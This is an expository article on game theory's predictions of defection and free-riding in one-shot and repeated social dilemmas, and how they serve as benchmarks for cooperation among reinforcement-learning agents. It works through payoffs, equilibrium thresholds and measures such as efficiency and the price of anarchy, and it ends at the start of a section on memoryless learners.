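# Game theory's predictions of defection and free-riding as yardsticks for cooperation among reinforcement-learning agents

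## What do dominance and free-riding predict, and what is a learner measured against?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of its best-known subjects is the social dilemma, a game in which individually rational choices leave everyone worse off than mutual cooperation would. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who care only about their own payoff both refuse to cooperate, although both would do better if both cooperated. In a public goods game, self-interested members of a group pay nothing into a common fund, although all of them would gain if everyone contributed.

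Reinforcement learning is a family of artificial intelligence methods in which a program, called an agent, improves through trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards actions that have brought higher rewards. When several such agents play a social dilemma against one another, nobody tells them to cooperate or defect. Researchers measure how far the agents' learned behaviour departs from what game theory predicts for rational, self-interested players.

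The comparison is informative only if the theory makes a definite prediction for the game being played. It does for the two games above, but in several other games called social dilemmas, the theory is consistent with a good deal of cooperation.

### Two games in which defection is dominant

*Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) retells the story behind the prisoner's dilemma. A district attorney separates two suspects and offers each the chance to confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other receives the maximum sentence. If both confess, both receive a moderate sentence, and if neither does, both receive the minimum. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, yet both would serve less time if neither confessed than if both did.

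The prisoner's dilemma has two players, two actions (cooperate or defect) and four payoffs. A player who defects on a cooperator earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Each player earns R, the reward, if both cooperate and P, the punishment, if both defect. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S.

If the other player cooperates, defecting pays T and cooperating pays R, and T is larger. If the other player defects, defecting pays P and cooperating pays S, and P is larger. Defection pays more in both cases, so it is the dominant action. In general, one action strictly dominates another if it pays more against every combination of choices the other players could make (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *CoopEval*). It weakly dominates the other if it never pays less and sometimes pays more. Since defection is dominant for both players, both defect. That outcome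 is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Each player gets P, although each would have received R if both had cooperated.

Theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S so that, in repeated play, two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. A common special case is the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c to provide the other player with a larger benefit b, so defecting saves c whatever the other player does.

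The linear public goods game carries the same conflict into a group. Each of n players receives y tokens and decides how many of them, g, to put into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor r, and all the players share it equally, including those who put nothing in. Player i therefore earns

π_i = y − g_i + (r/n) × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n).

The ratio r/n is the marginal per-capita return, the amount a player gets back from each unit contributed. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) derives the prediction from the effect of contributing one more token. The contributor gives up the token and gets r/n of it back, so their own payoff changes by −1 + r/n, which is negative whenever r is below n. This loss is the same however much the other players contribute. The group's total payoff changes by −1 + r, which is positive whenever r is above 1. When r is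 between 1 and n, therefore, contributing nothing is dominant, but the group's total is largest when everyone contributes fully.

Outside that range the conflict disappears. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in public goods games*, trained reinforcement-learning agents at different values of the multiplier r and set out what theory predicts for them. When r is below 1, keeping everything is dominant and is also best for the group. When r is above n, contributing is dominant, so an agent that contributes in a group of four with r = 5 is doing what a selfish player should.

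In Fehr and Gächter's game, for example, four players each start with 20 tokens, and every token contributed returns 0.4 to each player, so r = 1.6. If every player contributes either all 20 tokens or none, five outcomes are possible.

| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
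| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

*Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, which used the same parameters with human volunteers, works through the top two rows. If all four players contribute, they put in 80 tokens, the pot grows to 128, and each takes 32. If one of them keeps his 20 tokens, the pot shrinks to 96 and each share to 24, but the free-rider earns 44 because he also has the 20 he kept. Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 tokens more by keeping his 20, since contributing them returns him only 8. A lone contributor therefore earns 8, the lowest payoff in the table. But if all four keep their tokens, each earns 20, which is less than the 32 each would have earned if all had contributed.

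The game has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with more players. Dawes reports Hamburger's 1973 result that uniform, linear games of this kind are equivalent to games in which each participant plays identical prisoner's dilemmas against all the others at once. The prediction does not depend on group size. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* compared groups of 10 and 100, both with a marginal per-capita return of 0.3, and theory predicts zero contributions in each.

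The prediction depends only on whether −1 + r/n is below zero, not on how far below. With four players, a player loses a net 0.6 tokens for each token contributed when r = 1.6, but only 0.025 when r = 3.9. Theory predicts full free-riding in both games, but an agent that must learn from noisy rewards which action earns more has a much harder task in the second.

### Dilemmas in which defection is not dominant

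Dawes includes dominance in the definition of a social dilemma. Let D(m) be a defector's payoff when m players cooperate, and C(m) a cooperator's payoff when m players, including that cooperator, cooperate. A game with N players is a social dilemma if it meets two conditions. First, D(m) > C(m + 1) for every possible m, so a player always gets a higher payoff by defecting than by becoming one further cooperator. Second, D(0) < C(N), so everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. For any such game, game theory predicts zero cooperation in a single play.

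Wim Liebrand proposed a wider definition in 1983, which Liebrand, Wilke and colleagues (1986), in *Value Orientation and Conformity*, set beside that of Dawes. It drops the requirement of dominance. The defecting strategy has to pay best in at least one configuration of the others' choices and to harm the other players, and everyone's choosing it has to produce an outcome that all of them like less than one they could have had. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, a survey of learning in these games, adopt the wider definition and note that much of the literature does the same. Among two-player symmetric games with strictly ranked payoffs it admits three kinds, for which they give these examples:

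| Game | T | R | P | S | Pure-strategy equilibria in a single play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Both defect |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |

Fatima and colleagues describe the difference in terms of greed and fear. Greed is the temptation to defect on a cooperator (T > R), and fear is the worry about meeting a defector (P > S). Chicken involves only greed, because a player wants to defect on a cooperator but does better by giving way to a defector. The stag hunt involves only fear, because a player who is sure the partner will cooperate has no reason to defect. The prisoner's dilemma involves both, and since both favor defection, no belief about the partner can make cooperation the better choice.

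Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. With the payoffs above, a player whose partner cooperates half the time earns 2.5 on average from either action, so two players who each cooperate with probability 1/2 are in equilibrium. A researcher who observed 50 per cent cooperation in this game would therefore be wrong to call it a departure from rational self-interest. The volunteer's dilemma has a mixed equilibrium too. A volunteer always earns R, while an abstainer earns T if the other player volunteers and P if nobody does. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* gives the equilibrium probability of volunteering as (R − P)/(T − P). With T = 4, R = 3 and P = 1, that probability is 2/3.

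Larger groups give the same result. Liebrand and colleagues put students into groups of eight and had each group play a prisoner's dilemma, a chicken game or a trust game, their name for the many-player stag hunt. In their chicken game, defecting pays more if at least five of the seven other players cooperate, and cooperating pays more if four or fewer do. A group with five cooperators and three defectors is therefore in equilibrium, with a cooperation rate of 62.5 per cent. The students defected most in the prisoner's dilemma, less in chicken and least in the trust game. Averaging results across different types of social dilemma hides these differences.

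In a threshold public goods game, the group receives the benefit only if contributions reach a minimum, so free-riding is not always dominant. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) considers what a player gains by switching from one action to the other when k of the others have already chosen it. In the worked case above, the gain from contributing is −12 for every k, so free-riding is dominant. Now let a contribution cost c, and let everyone receive a benefit b if at least θ players contribute. If exactly θ − 1 others contribute, the player is pivotal and gains b − c by contributing. Otherwise, the gain is −c. If b is larger than c, the sign of the gain changes with k and neither action is dominant.

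A game with a contribution threshold typically has two kinds of equilibrium: nobody contributes, or contributions meet the threshold exactly. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) uses a recycling task for pairs of people. If both participants throw everything into the black bin, each earns €14.20 and neither can gain by recycling alone. In the other equilibria, the pair just reaches the threshold. In the only symmetric one, each participant recycles 42 items and leaves 14 for the black bin, so three quarters of all choices are cooperative. *Generalized Social Dilemmas* treats a related game, in which the good grows with the number of cooperators once the threshold is passed. It classes this game as a "relaxed" social dilemma because defection stops being the better choice when one more cooperator would complete the threshold. Authors differ over the label,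 but it matters less for measuring learners than whether a dominant action exists.

### How an independent learner plays

Most learners in this literature are independent, meaning that each agent updates its own estimates from its own rewards and treats the other players as part of its environment. The simplest widely used method is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action a in state s. The state is the information the agent can condition its choice on, such as the pair of actions from the previous round. A memoryless learner conditions on nothing and so has a single state, which means that in the prisoner's dilemma it keeps only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

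After each round the agent revises the estimate for the action it has just taken. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, write the rule as

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + γ × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the payoff just received, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in that state. The discount factor γ is the weight on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. The learning rate α sets how much of the old estimate the new experience replaces. For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0 has an estimate of 2 for defecting, then defects against a cooperator and earns 4. Its new estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 if α = 0.1, and 3 if α = 0.5. A higher learning rate makes the estimate depend more on the last few rounds and less on earlier ones.

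The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, one unlucky early result could permanently shut out the better action. Exploration, which means deliberately choosing actions other than the one currently estimated to be best, guards against this. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. With two actions, half of the random picks fall on the lower-ranked one, so an agent that has firmly learned to defect still cooperates in a share ε/2 of its rounds, or 5 per cent when ε is 0.1. Unless the experimenter switches exploration off before measuring, the observed cooperation rate cannot reach the predicted zero, and the remaining cooperation reflects the experimenter's choice of ε rather than anything the agent has learned.

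Such agents are likely to find the dominant action. If a partner cooperates with probability p, defecting earns pT + (1 − p)P on average and cooperating earns pR + (1 − p)S. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, defecting earns 2 + 2p and cooperating earns 1 + 2p, so defecting is ahead by 1 at every p. An agent that samples both actions against a partner whose p stays fixed will rank defection first. Tewolde and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier work on multi-agent learning that independent learning in single-shot dilemmas tends towards defection.

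But the partner is learning too, so its behavior changes. Fatima and colleagues call this non-stationarity the key challenge of learning with several agents, and in a dilemma it can undermine the argument from dominance. An agent may have formed its estimate for cooperating while the partner mostly cooperated, and its estimate for defecting after the partner had turned to defection. The agent then compares something close to R with something close to P, or 3 with 2, and cooperation looks better. The proof that defection is dominant instead compares T with R and P with S, holding the other player's action fixed in each comparison.

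### Why the prediction serves as a yardstick, and what it takes for granted

A dominance prediction is unusually easy to apply because it follows from the payoffs alone, with no parameters to fit to data and no assumptions about what players believe about each other. Games with several equilibria are harder to predict because, as Fatima and colleagues point out, classical theory leaves open which equilibrium the players will reach and how they would get there.

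These predictions have a further advantage as yardsticks for artificial agents, because the experimenter writes the agent's reward. Dawes distinguishes payoffs, such as money, from utilities, which are whatever in fact guides a person's choice. He observes that few people would take $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend over $498 each. When people cooperate in an experiment, altruism, social norms or conscience may have changed the game they are really playing, so their cooperation need not count against the theory of rational choice. But if a reinforcement-learning agent's reward is its own payoff and nothing else, its cooperation cannot come from concern for the other player and must come from the learning process or the structure of the interaction. Repetition, for instance, can make cooperation an equilibrium as well.

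The theory's assumptions fit reinforcement-learning agents less well. Fatima and colleagues describe classical analysis as having players reason their way to an equilibrium with common knowledge of the rules, the payoffs and one another's rationality. Fehr and Gächter state that subjects in their ten-period experiment will contribute nothing in every period if all of them are rational money-maximisers and this is common knowledge. The single-play argument requires only that a player knows their own payoffs and picks the action with the higher payoff. A Q-learner starts without knowing its payoffs. It sees a reward only for the action it took and cannot work out what the other action would have earned in the same round.

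The prediction therefore describes what a fully informed player would do, but not whether or how quickly an uninformed one would learn to do it. Agents that cooperate more than predicted may have found something better than mutual defection, or they may not yet have learned that defecting earns a higher reward. The amount of excess cooperation alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

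### Measuring the distance

The most common measure is the cooperation rate, the share of choices that are cooperative over a stated set of rounds, agents and runs. Where players can contribute any part of their endowment, the average contribution as a share of the endowment is used instead. The choice of rounds matters a great deal for learners, because a rate over all rounds includes the early ones, when agents act nearly at random, while a rate over the last thousand rounds describes the behavior they have settled into. Because the rate is an average, very different patterns of play can produce the same value.

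The efficiency index measures welfare, meaning the sum of all players' payoffs. It takes the welfare that the agents achieved above the predicted outcome and divides it by the most that they could have gained:

efficiency = (W − W_predicted) / (W_best − W_predicted).

A value of 0 means the agents did no better than theory predicts, and 1 means they achieved the highest possible welfare. In the four-player public goods game, the predicted welfare is 80 and the highest possible is 128. A group with three contributors and one free-rider reaches 116, which gives a value of (116 − 80)/(128 − 80), or 0.75. The cooperation rate is also 0.75, and the two measures are always equal in a linear public goods game.

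In other games, the cooperation rate and efficiency can differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, they agree for every pattern of play only if T + S = R + P. With the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a pair in which one player always cooperates and the other always defects has a cooperation rate of 0.5 but an efficiency of (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. The gap can be much larger in games with a threshold. Suppose four players each choose whether to contribute 1, and everyone receives 2 if at least three contribute. With universal free-riding as the baseline, two contributors give a cooperation rate of 0.5 but an efficiency of −0.4, because their contributions produce no benefit. Three contributors give an efficiency of 1. A fourth raises the cooperation rate to 1 but lowers efficiency to 0.8, because the extra contribution adds no benefit. The game also has equilibria with exactly three contributors,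 so an efficiency figure cannot be interpreted unless the researcher says which equilibrium is the baseline.

The price of anarchy avoids that choice by always using the worst equilibrium. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the highest achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium. For the four-player public goods game it is 128/80 = 1.6, which is simply r. For the stag hunt in the table above it is 8/4 = 2, even though mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium there. The ratio depends only on the game, so it measures how much the agents could gain over the worst equilibrium, and other measures are needed to show how much of that gain they achieved. It also depends on where the payoff scale starts. If each of the four players in the public goods game receives a further 100 tokens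 regardless of what they do, the price of anarchy falls from 1.6 to 1.1, while every incentive and the efficiency index stay the same. In a donation game, the ratio is undefined because mutual defection gives zero welfare.

Duque and colleagues used the measure to check whether InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk, was a social dilemma, as its designers had presented it. The game is too complicated to solve exactly, so they trained agents on it and estimated the ratio from the results. With the default settings, the ratio was close to 1, and the agents' final behaviour did not change even when the investors' reward depended almost entirely on companies' environmental and social scores. A gap between selfish and collective play appeared only after the researchers multiplied the effect of spending on climate mitigation by 70. This kind of estimate uses trained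 agents as a stand-in for the equilibrium, so it cannot also serve as an independent standard for judging those same agents.

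## What does theory predict when the game is repeated?

Defection is dominant in a single prisoner's dilemma, but learning agents usually play the same game thousands of times. If the partner remembers earlier rounds, a player who defects now may lose the partner's cooperation later, so defecting is not necessarily the best choice. Theory's prediction then depends on whether the players know which round is the last, how much they value later payoffs, and what they observe and remember of earlier play.

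### When both players know the last round

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had students play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and set R, the reward for mutual cooperation, at 32, 40 or 48 in different sessions. These payoffs are convenient for comparing predictions because R is the only payoff that varied.

Suppose two players play the R = 40 version ten times, and both know that the tenth round is the last. Nothing they do in that round can affect later play, so each defects, as in a single game. In round nine, both can foresee that they will defect in round ten whatever they do now, so they defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Each player ends up with 250 points, although ten rounds of mutual cooperation would have brought 400. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues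 (1982) point out in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that every Nash equilibrium leads to defection in every round, whatever the fixed number of rounds.

The argument works because the final round has only one equilibrium. Chicken and the stag hunt have several, and repeating such a game even a fixed number of times can support many more outcomes (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986, *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*). The players can let their earlier behavior decide which equilibrium they play at the end, so a player who deviates early risks a lower payoff in the final rounds.

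An agent that learns by trial and error has to go through the same steps in the same order. Defecting in round nine becomes safe only once the partner defects in round ten regardless, so cooperation can last a long time in the early rounds after it has collapsed in the later ones. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found in simulations of evolutionary dynamics that cooperation eventually died out, but that partial cooperation could last for long periods. A researcher who stopped the process too early would mistake this temporary cooperation for a stable departure from theory.

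The agent must also be able to tell which round it is in. If its state contains only the previous round's actions, it cannot choose to defect only in the last round, so cooperation can be an equilibrium among such agents even though the game has a fixed end. Nachbar gives a similar explanation for the success of cooperation in a simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Axelrod had restricted the available strategies, and the restricted game had many cooperative equilibria and no equilibrium of pure defection.

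### How a small doubt can sustain cooperation

Kreps and his co-authors wanted to explain why people often cooperate for a while in games of fixed length. In their main model, one player, Column, believes there is a small probability q that the other player, Row, can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous action. Otherwise Row is rational and selfish, like Column.

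If a selfish Row defects after Column has cooperated, Column knows that Row is not a tit-for-tat player. Backward induction then applies, and both defect for the rest of the game. If Row keeps imitating tit-for-tat, Column has a reason to cooperate, because a tit-for-tat player would return the cooperation in every remaining round. Row gains more from letting Column go on believing that it may be a tit-for-tat player than from a single gain of T − R, until so few rounds remain that this is no longer true and cooperation breaks down.

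Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. Leaving aside equilibria that another equilibrium improves on, nobody defects while more than

1 + (2a − 4b + 2q)/q

rounds remain. Here a and b are the values of T and S on a scale that sets P to 0 and R to 1. With R = 40, a is 25/15 and b is −13/15, so a 10 per cent chance of meeting tit-for-tat gives a limit of 71 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, both players therefore cooperate for at least the first 929. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the limit rises to 683, and they still cooperate for at least the first 317. The true period of defection may be much shorter, since the authors acknowledge that their limits are loose.

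Cooperation can arise even when Column knows that Row is selfish, as long as Row is not sure that Column knows it. Row then imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because doing so benefits Column. Theory predicts defection only if Row's rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on indefinitely. The number of rounds must also be common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from this condition is enough to make cooperation possible.

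This effect depends on what the players doubt. Kreps and colleagues also consider a player who might enjoy mutual cooperation. If only one player's enjoyment is in doubt, defection in every round remains the only equilibrium. If both players have such doubts about each other, cooperation becomes possible but is not guaranteed. Fudenberg and Maskin show that by varying the kind of irrationality players suspect, while keeping its probability tiny, a theorist can support almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold them to. These models do not directly explain cooperation by an independent Q-learner, which has no beliefs about its partner's type, but they do show that a fixed number of rounds is not enough, on its own, to predict defection.

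### When nobody knows the last round

Now suppose that after every round the game continues with probability γ. A payoff two rounds ahead then counts for γ² of its face value, because the game may end before the players reach it. The calculation is the same if the game never ends and players care less about later payoffs, so γ can stand for either a continuation probability or a discount factor, as Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note. A player who earns x in every round has a total value of

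x + γx + γ²x + … = x/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.75, the game lasts four rounds on average, and permanent mutual cooperation at R = 40 is worth 160. Backward induction does not apply because it starts from a known last round, and this game has none.

Under Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem for infinitely repeated two-player games, any feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more than the lowest payoff the other could hold them to. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of play, so no player relies on a threat they would not want to carry out. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure at least P, the payoff for mutual defection, by defecting, so any feasible pair in which both payoffs exceed P qualifies.

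For larger groups, the full theorem needs an extra condition on the payoffs, but an older result by the economist James Friedman covers any number of players. In his result, players follow an agreed pattern until someone deviates, then play the one-shot equilibrium forever. This punishment is enough for the prisoner's dilemma and the linear public goods game, because their one-shot equilibrium, universal defection, is the worst outcome the other players can impose on a deviator.

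The theorem explains how selfish players can cooperate, but it allows many cooperation rates rather than predicting one. At R = 40, two patient players can cooperate always or never. They can also take turns exploiting each other, which gives each an average of (50 + 12)/2 = 31, more than the 25 from mutual defection. A player will accept being exploited on its turn, rather than trigger permanent defection, if γ is at least (P − S)/(T − P) = 13/25, or 0.52. At γ = 0.75, cooperation rates of 0, 50 and 100 per cent are therefore all equilibrium outcomes. Sufficiently patient players could sustain rates in between by mixing periods of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The economist Jean Tirole called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches", as quoted in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016).

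### Four strategies and the patience they require

Most work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma refers to four strategies. Always defect ignores the past. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last action. Grim trigger cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last action if that earned T or R and switches if it earned P or S. The last three all begin by cooperating. A player needs to remember only the previous round to follow any of them:

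| Strategy | Both cooperated | I cooperated, partner defected | I defected, partner cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether each of the sixteen deterministic strategies that depend only on the previous round is a best reply to itself from every state. Three strategies met this condition over a range of discount factors (γ). Always defect meets it at every γ, because defection is the best reply to a partner who will defect whatever happens. Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift meet it if γ is high enough.

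To find the threshold for grim trigger, compare cooperating for ever with defecting. Cooperation is worth R/(1 − γ). A defector earns T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting. The punishment is credible because, once both players expect permanent defection, neither gains by cooperating alone.

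Win-stay lose-shift punishes for only one round. If a player defects on a cooperating partner, the outcome is T for the defector and S for the partner. Both then defect and earn P, after which both switch back to cooperation. The deviation therefore affects two rounds, in which the player earns T + γP and could have earned R + γR. Cooperation is at least as good when

γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

The same comparison applies after mutual defection, when the strategy calls for cooperation. After one player exploits the other, the strategy calls for both to defect. A player who cooperated instead would earn S and delay the return to mutual cooperation.

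| R | Grim trigger needs γ of at least | Win-stay lose-shift needs γ of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18/25 = 0.72 | 18/7 = 2.57, which is impossible |
| 40 | 10/25 = 0.40 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| 48 | 2/25 = 0.08 | 2/23 = 0.09 |

With R = 32, one round of mutual defection lowers a player's payoff by only 7 points, less than the 18 gained by defecting, so win-stay lose-shift is not an equilibrium however patient the players are. Taking turns still requires a γ of only 0.52. Players with γ = 0.6 could therefore sustain turn-taking but not permanent mutual cooperation.

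Even when the threshold for cooperation is met, cooperating may be worth only slightly more than defecting. At R = 40 and γ = 0.75, permanent cooperation is worth 160. Against grim trigger, a defector gets 125. Against win-stay lose-shift, a player who defects once and then returns to the strategy gets 158.75, less than 1 per cent below the value of cooperating. A rational player would notice the difference, but an agent estimating these values from noisy experience might easily rank them in the wrong order.

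Tit-for-tat fails the test because, after a single defection, two tit-for-tat players copy each other's last action and take turns exploiting one another indefinitely. The player who defected could end this cycle by cooperating twice in a row. At R = 40 and γ = 0.75, doing so would earn that player 40 + 0.75 × 40 = 70 over the two rounds after the partner's retaliation, compared with 50 + 0.75 × 12 = 59 from continuing the cycle. Tit-for-tat can still be a Nash equilibrium, since two players who start by cooperating never enter the cycle, but it is generally not subgame-perfect. Usui and Ueda find an exception only where T + S = R + P and the discount factor takes one exact value.

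### Choosing among the equilibria

The grim-trigger threshold does not depend on S, the payoff from cooperating with a defector. But S matters to a player who is unsure whether the partner will cooperate, so researchers have borrowed a criterion called risk dominance from the study of games with several equilibria.

To apply it, they reduce the repeated game to a choice between grim trigger and always defect. Let p be the probability that the partner plays grim trigger. Against grim trigger, playing grim trigger earns R/(1 − γ) − T − γP/(1 − γ) more than always defecting. At R = 40 and γ = 0.75, this difference is 160 − 125 = 35. Against a partner who always defects, grim trigger earns P − S = 13 less in the first round and the same afterwards. The two strategies have the same expected payoff when 35p = 13(1 − p), which gives p = 13/48, or about 0.27.

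This critical probability is the size of the basin of attraction of always defect, meaning the range of beliefs for which defection is better. A player who thinks the partner is less than 27 per cent likely to play grim trigger should defect. With R = 32, the gain from matched cooperation shrinks to 3, and the basin grows to 13/16, or about 0.81. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in both games at this γ, but with R = 32 a player should try it only if they think the partner is more than about 81 per cent likely to play grim trigger.

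Cooperation is risk-dominant if grim trigger is the better choice against a partner equally likely to play either strategy, so the basin must be no larger than one half. Rearranging the comparison gives

γ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S).

For R = 32, 40 and 48 the thresholds are 0.82, 0.61 and 0.39, all higher than those for grim trigger. Unlike the grim-trigger threshold, the criterion depends on S. If S falls from 12 to −10 in the R = 40 game, the grim-trigger threshold stays at 0.40, but the basin at γ = 0.75 grows from 0.27 to exactly 0.5.

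These criteria depend on which strategies the theorist admits and on what the players are assumed to believe, so they do not follow from rationality as dominance does. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives a different critical discount factor for players who can talk before they choose. The size of the basin has still been useful for organizing results from laboratory experiments. For learning agents it can only be a rough guide, because an agent that begins by acting at random is not playing a mixture of grim trigger and always defect, and it can learn little about either strategy from its partner's early behavior.

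### Larger groups

Grim trigger extends directly to the linear public goods game. Everyone contributes the full endowment y until someone falls short, and then nobody contributes again. A cooperating player earns ry per round. A player who free-rides on n − 1 contributors keeps y and receives (r/n)(n − 1)y from the pot, then earns only y in later rounds. Putting these payoffs in place of R, T and P in the grim-trigger formula gives

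γ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

In Fehr and Gächter's game, with four players and r = 1.6, the threshold is 2.4/4.8 = 0.50. With ten players, the threshold rises to 8.4/14.4 = 0.58 if r stays at 1.6. If the marginal per-capita return stays at 0.4 instead, r becomes 4 and the threshold falls to 6/36 = 0.17.

If the multiplier r is fixed, each contributor in a larger group gets back less of their own contribution, so they gain more by free-riding. If the per-capita return is fixed instead, the gain from free-riding doesn't change with group size, but a larger group produces more for everyone, so its members lose more when cooperation ends. Researchers who report an effect of group size in a repeated game therefore need to state which quantity they held constant.

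The threshold is the same for smaller contributions because the gain from free-riding and the later loss shrink in proportion. If everyone is supposed to give half the endowment instead of all of it, both are halved. Above the threshold, any common contribution level from nothing to the full endowment can be an equilibrium, so theory does not predict a single contribution rate for groups, just as it does not for pairs.

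Strategic uncertainty is harder to extend to larger groups. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues examine how far the criteria for two players can predict behavior in such groups. In the four-player game at γ = 0.75, suppose each of the others plays either grim trigger or always defect. A player should contribute if the probability that all three others will contribute is at least 1/3. If the three choose independently, each must be about 69 per cent likely to contribute, since 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 is about 1/3. If they all make the same choice, 33 per cent is enough. The basin therefore depends on how the others' choices are assumed to be related, an assumption that isn't needed with a single partner.

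### What players can see and remember

All these thresholds assume that players observe one another's past actions perfectly. Suppose instead that two grim-trigger players rely on a shared signal, which always reveals a defection but also gives a false alarm in a fraction e of the rounds in which both cooperate. Each false alarm ends cooperation for good, so it has the same effect as a lower chance of continuing to cooperate. The condition becomes

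γ(1 − e) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 40 and false alarms in one round out of ten, the required γ rises from 0.40 to 0.44. With R = 32, it rises from 0.72 to 0.80. Cooperation also yields less, because it eventually breaks down by accident. Fudenberg and Maskin cite a stronger result for games in which players cannot see one another's moves and chance affects the outcomes. In such games, even almost perfectly patient players may be unable to reach payoffs that players with no discounting could sustain.

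Exploration causes similar accidents even when observation is perfect. With ε = 0.1, an agent that otherwise follows a fixed strategy chooses the other action in 5 per cent of rounds. Two such agents using win-stay lose-shift soon recover from an accidental defection, and their long-run cooperation rate is about 86 per cent. Two agents using the memory-one form of grim trigger return to cooperation only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, and their rate is about 7 per cent. Two agents that always defect reach 5 per cent under the same exploration. Agents with a cooperative but unforgiving strategy can therefore have a cooperation rate close to the one-shot prediction.

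Mistakes also affect which strategies are likely to last. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2020) study patient players who occasionally make mistakes and conclude that unforgiving strategies cannot be robust.

If partners change from round to round, players need to know what a new partner did to others. Tewolde and colleagues explain that it may also help to know whom that partner was facing. Otherwise an observer cannot tell a player who defected to punish a free-rider from one who defected out of greed.

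Memory matters as much as observation because, as Bertrand and colleagues stress, agents without access to past actions cannot learn to retaliate. If neither player can respond to the past, defecting today has no effect on the partner's strategy tomorrow, and defection is the only equilibrium at any discount factor. A memoryless Q-learner includes the same future-value term in its estimates for cooperating and defecting, so the term cancels out when the agent compares them. This prediction holds only if both players lack memory. Against a tit-for-tat partner, an agent restricted to a constant action would earn 40 per round by always cooperating but only 25 per round, after the first, by always defecting.

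The table shows what theory predicts for selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma and the linear public goods game, assuming that players who can respond to past actions observe them perfectly.

| Setting | Prediction |
|---|---|
| One-shot | Defection or zero contributions, because these are dominant |
| Repeated, with a known end | Defection in every round if rationality and the number of rounds are common knowledge; some small doubts allow cooperation until near the end |
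| Repeated, with no known end | Defection is always an equilibrium; above the grim-trigger threshold full cooperation is one too, and there is no single predicted rate |
| Repeated, but no player has memory | Defection in every round, whatever the discount factor |

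## Do learners without memory settle on the dominant action?

Memoryless learners offer the clearest test of the prediction of defection. They cannot respond to the past, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium between them, and retaliation cannot explain any cooperation.

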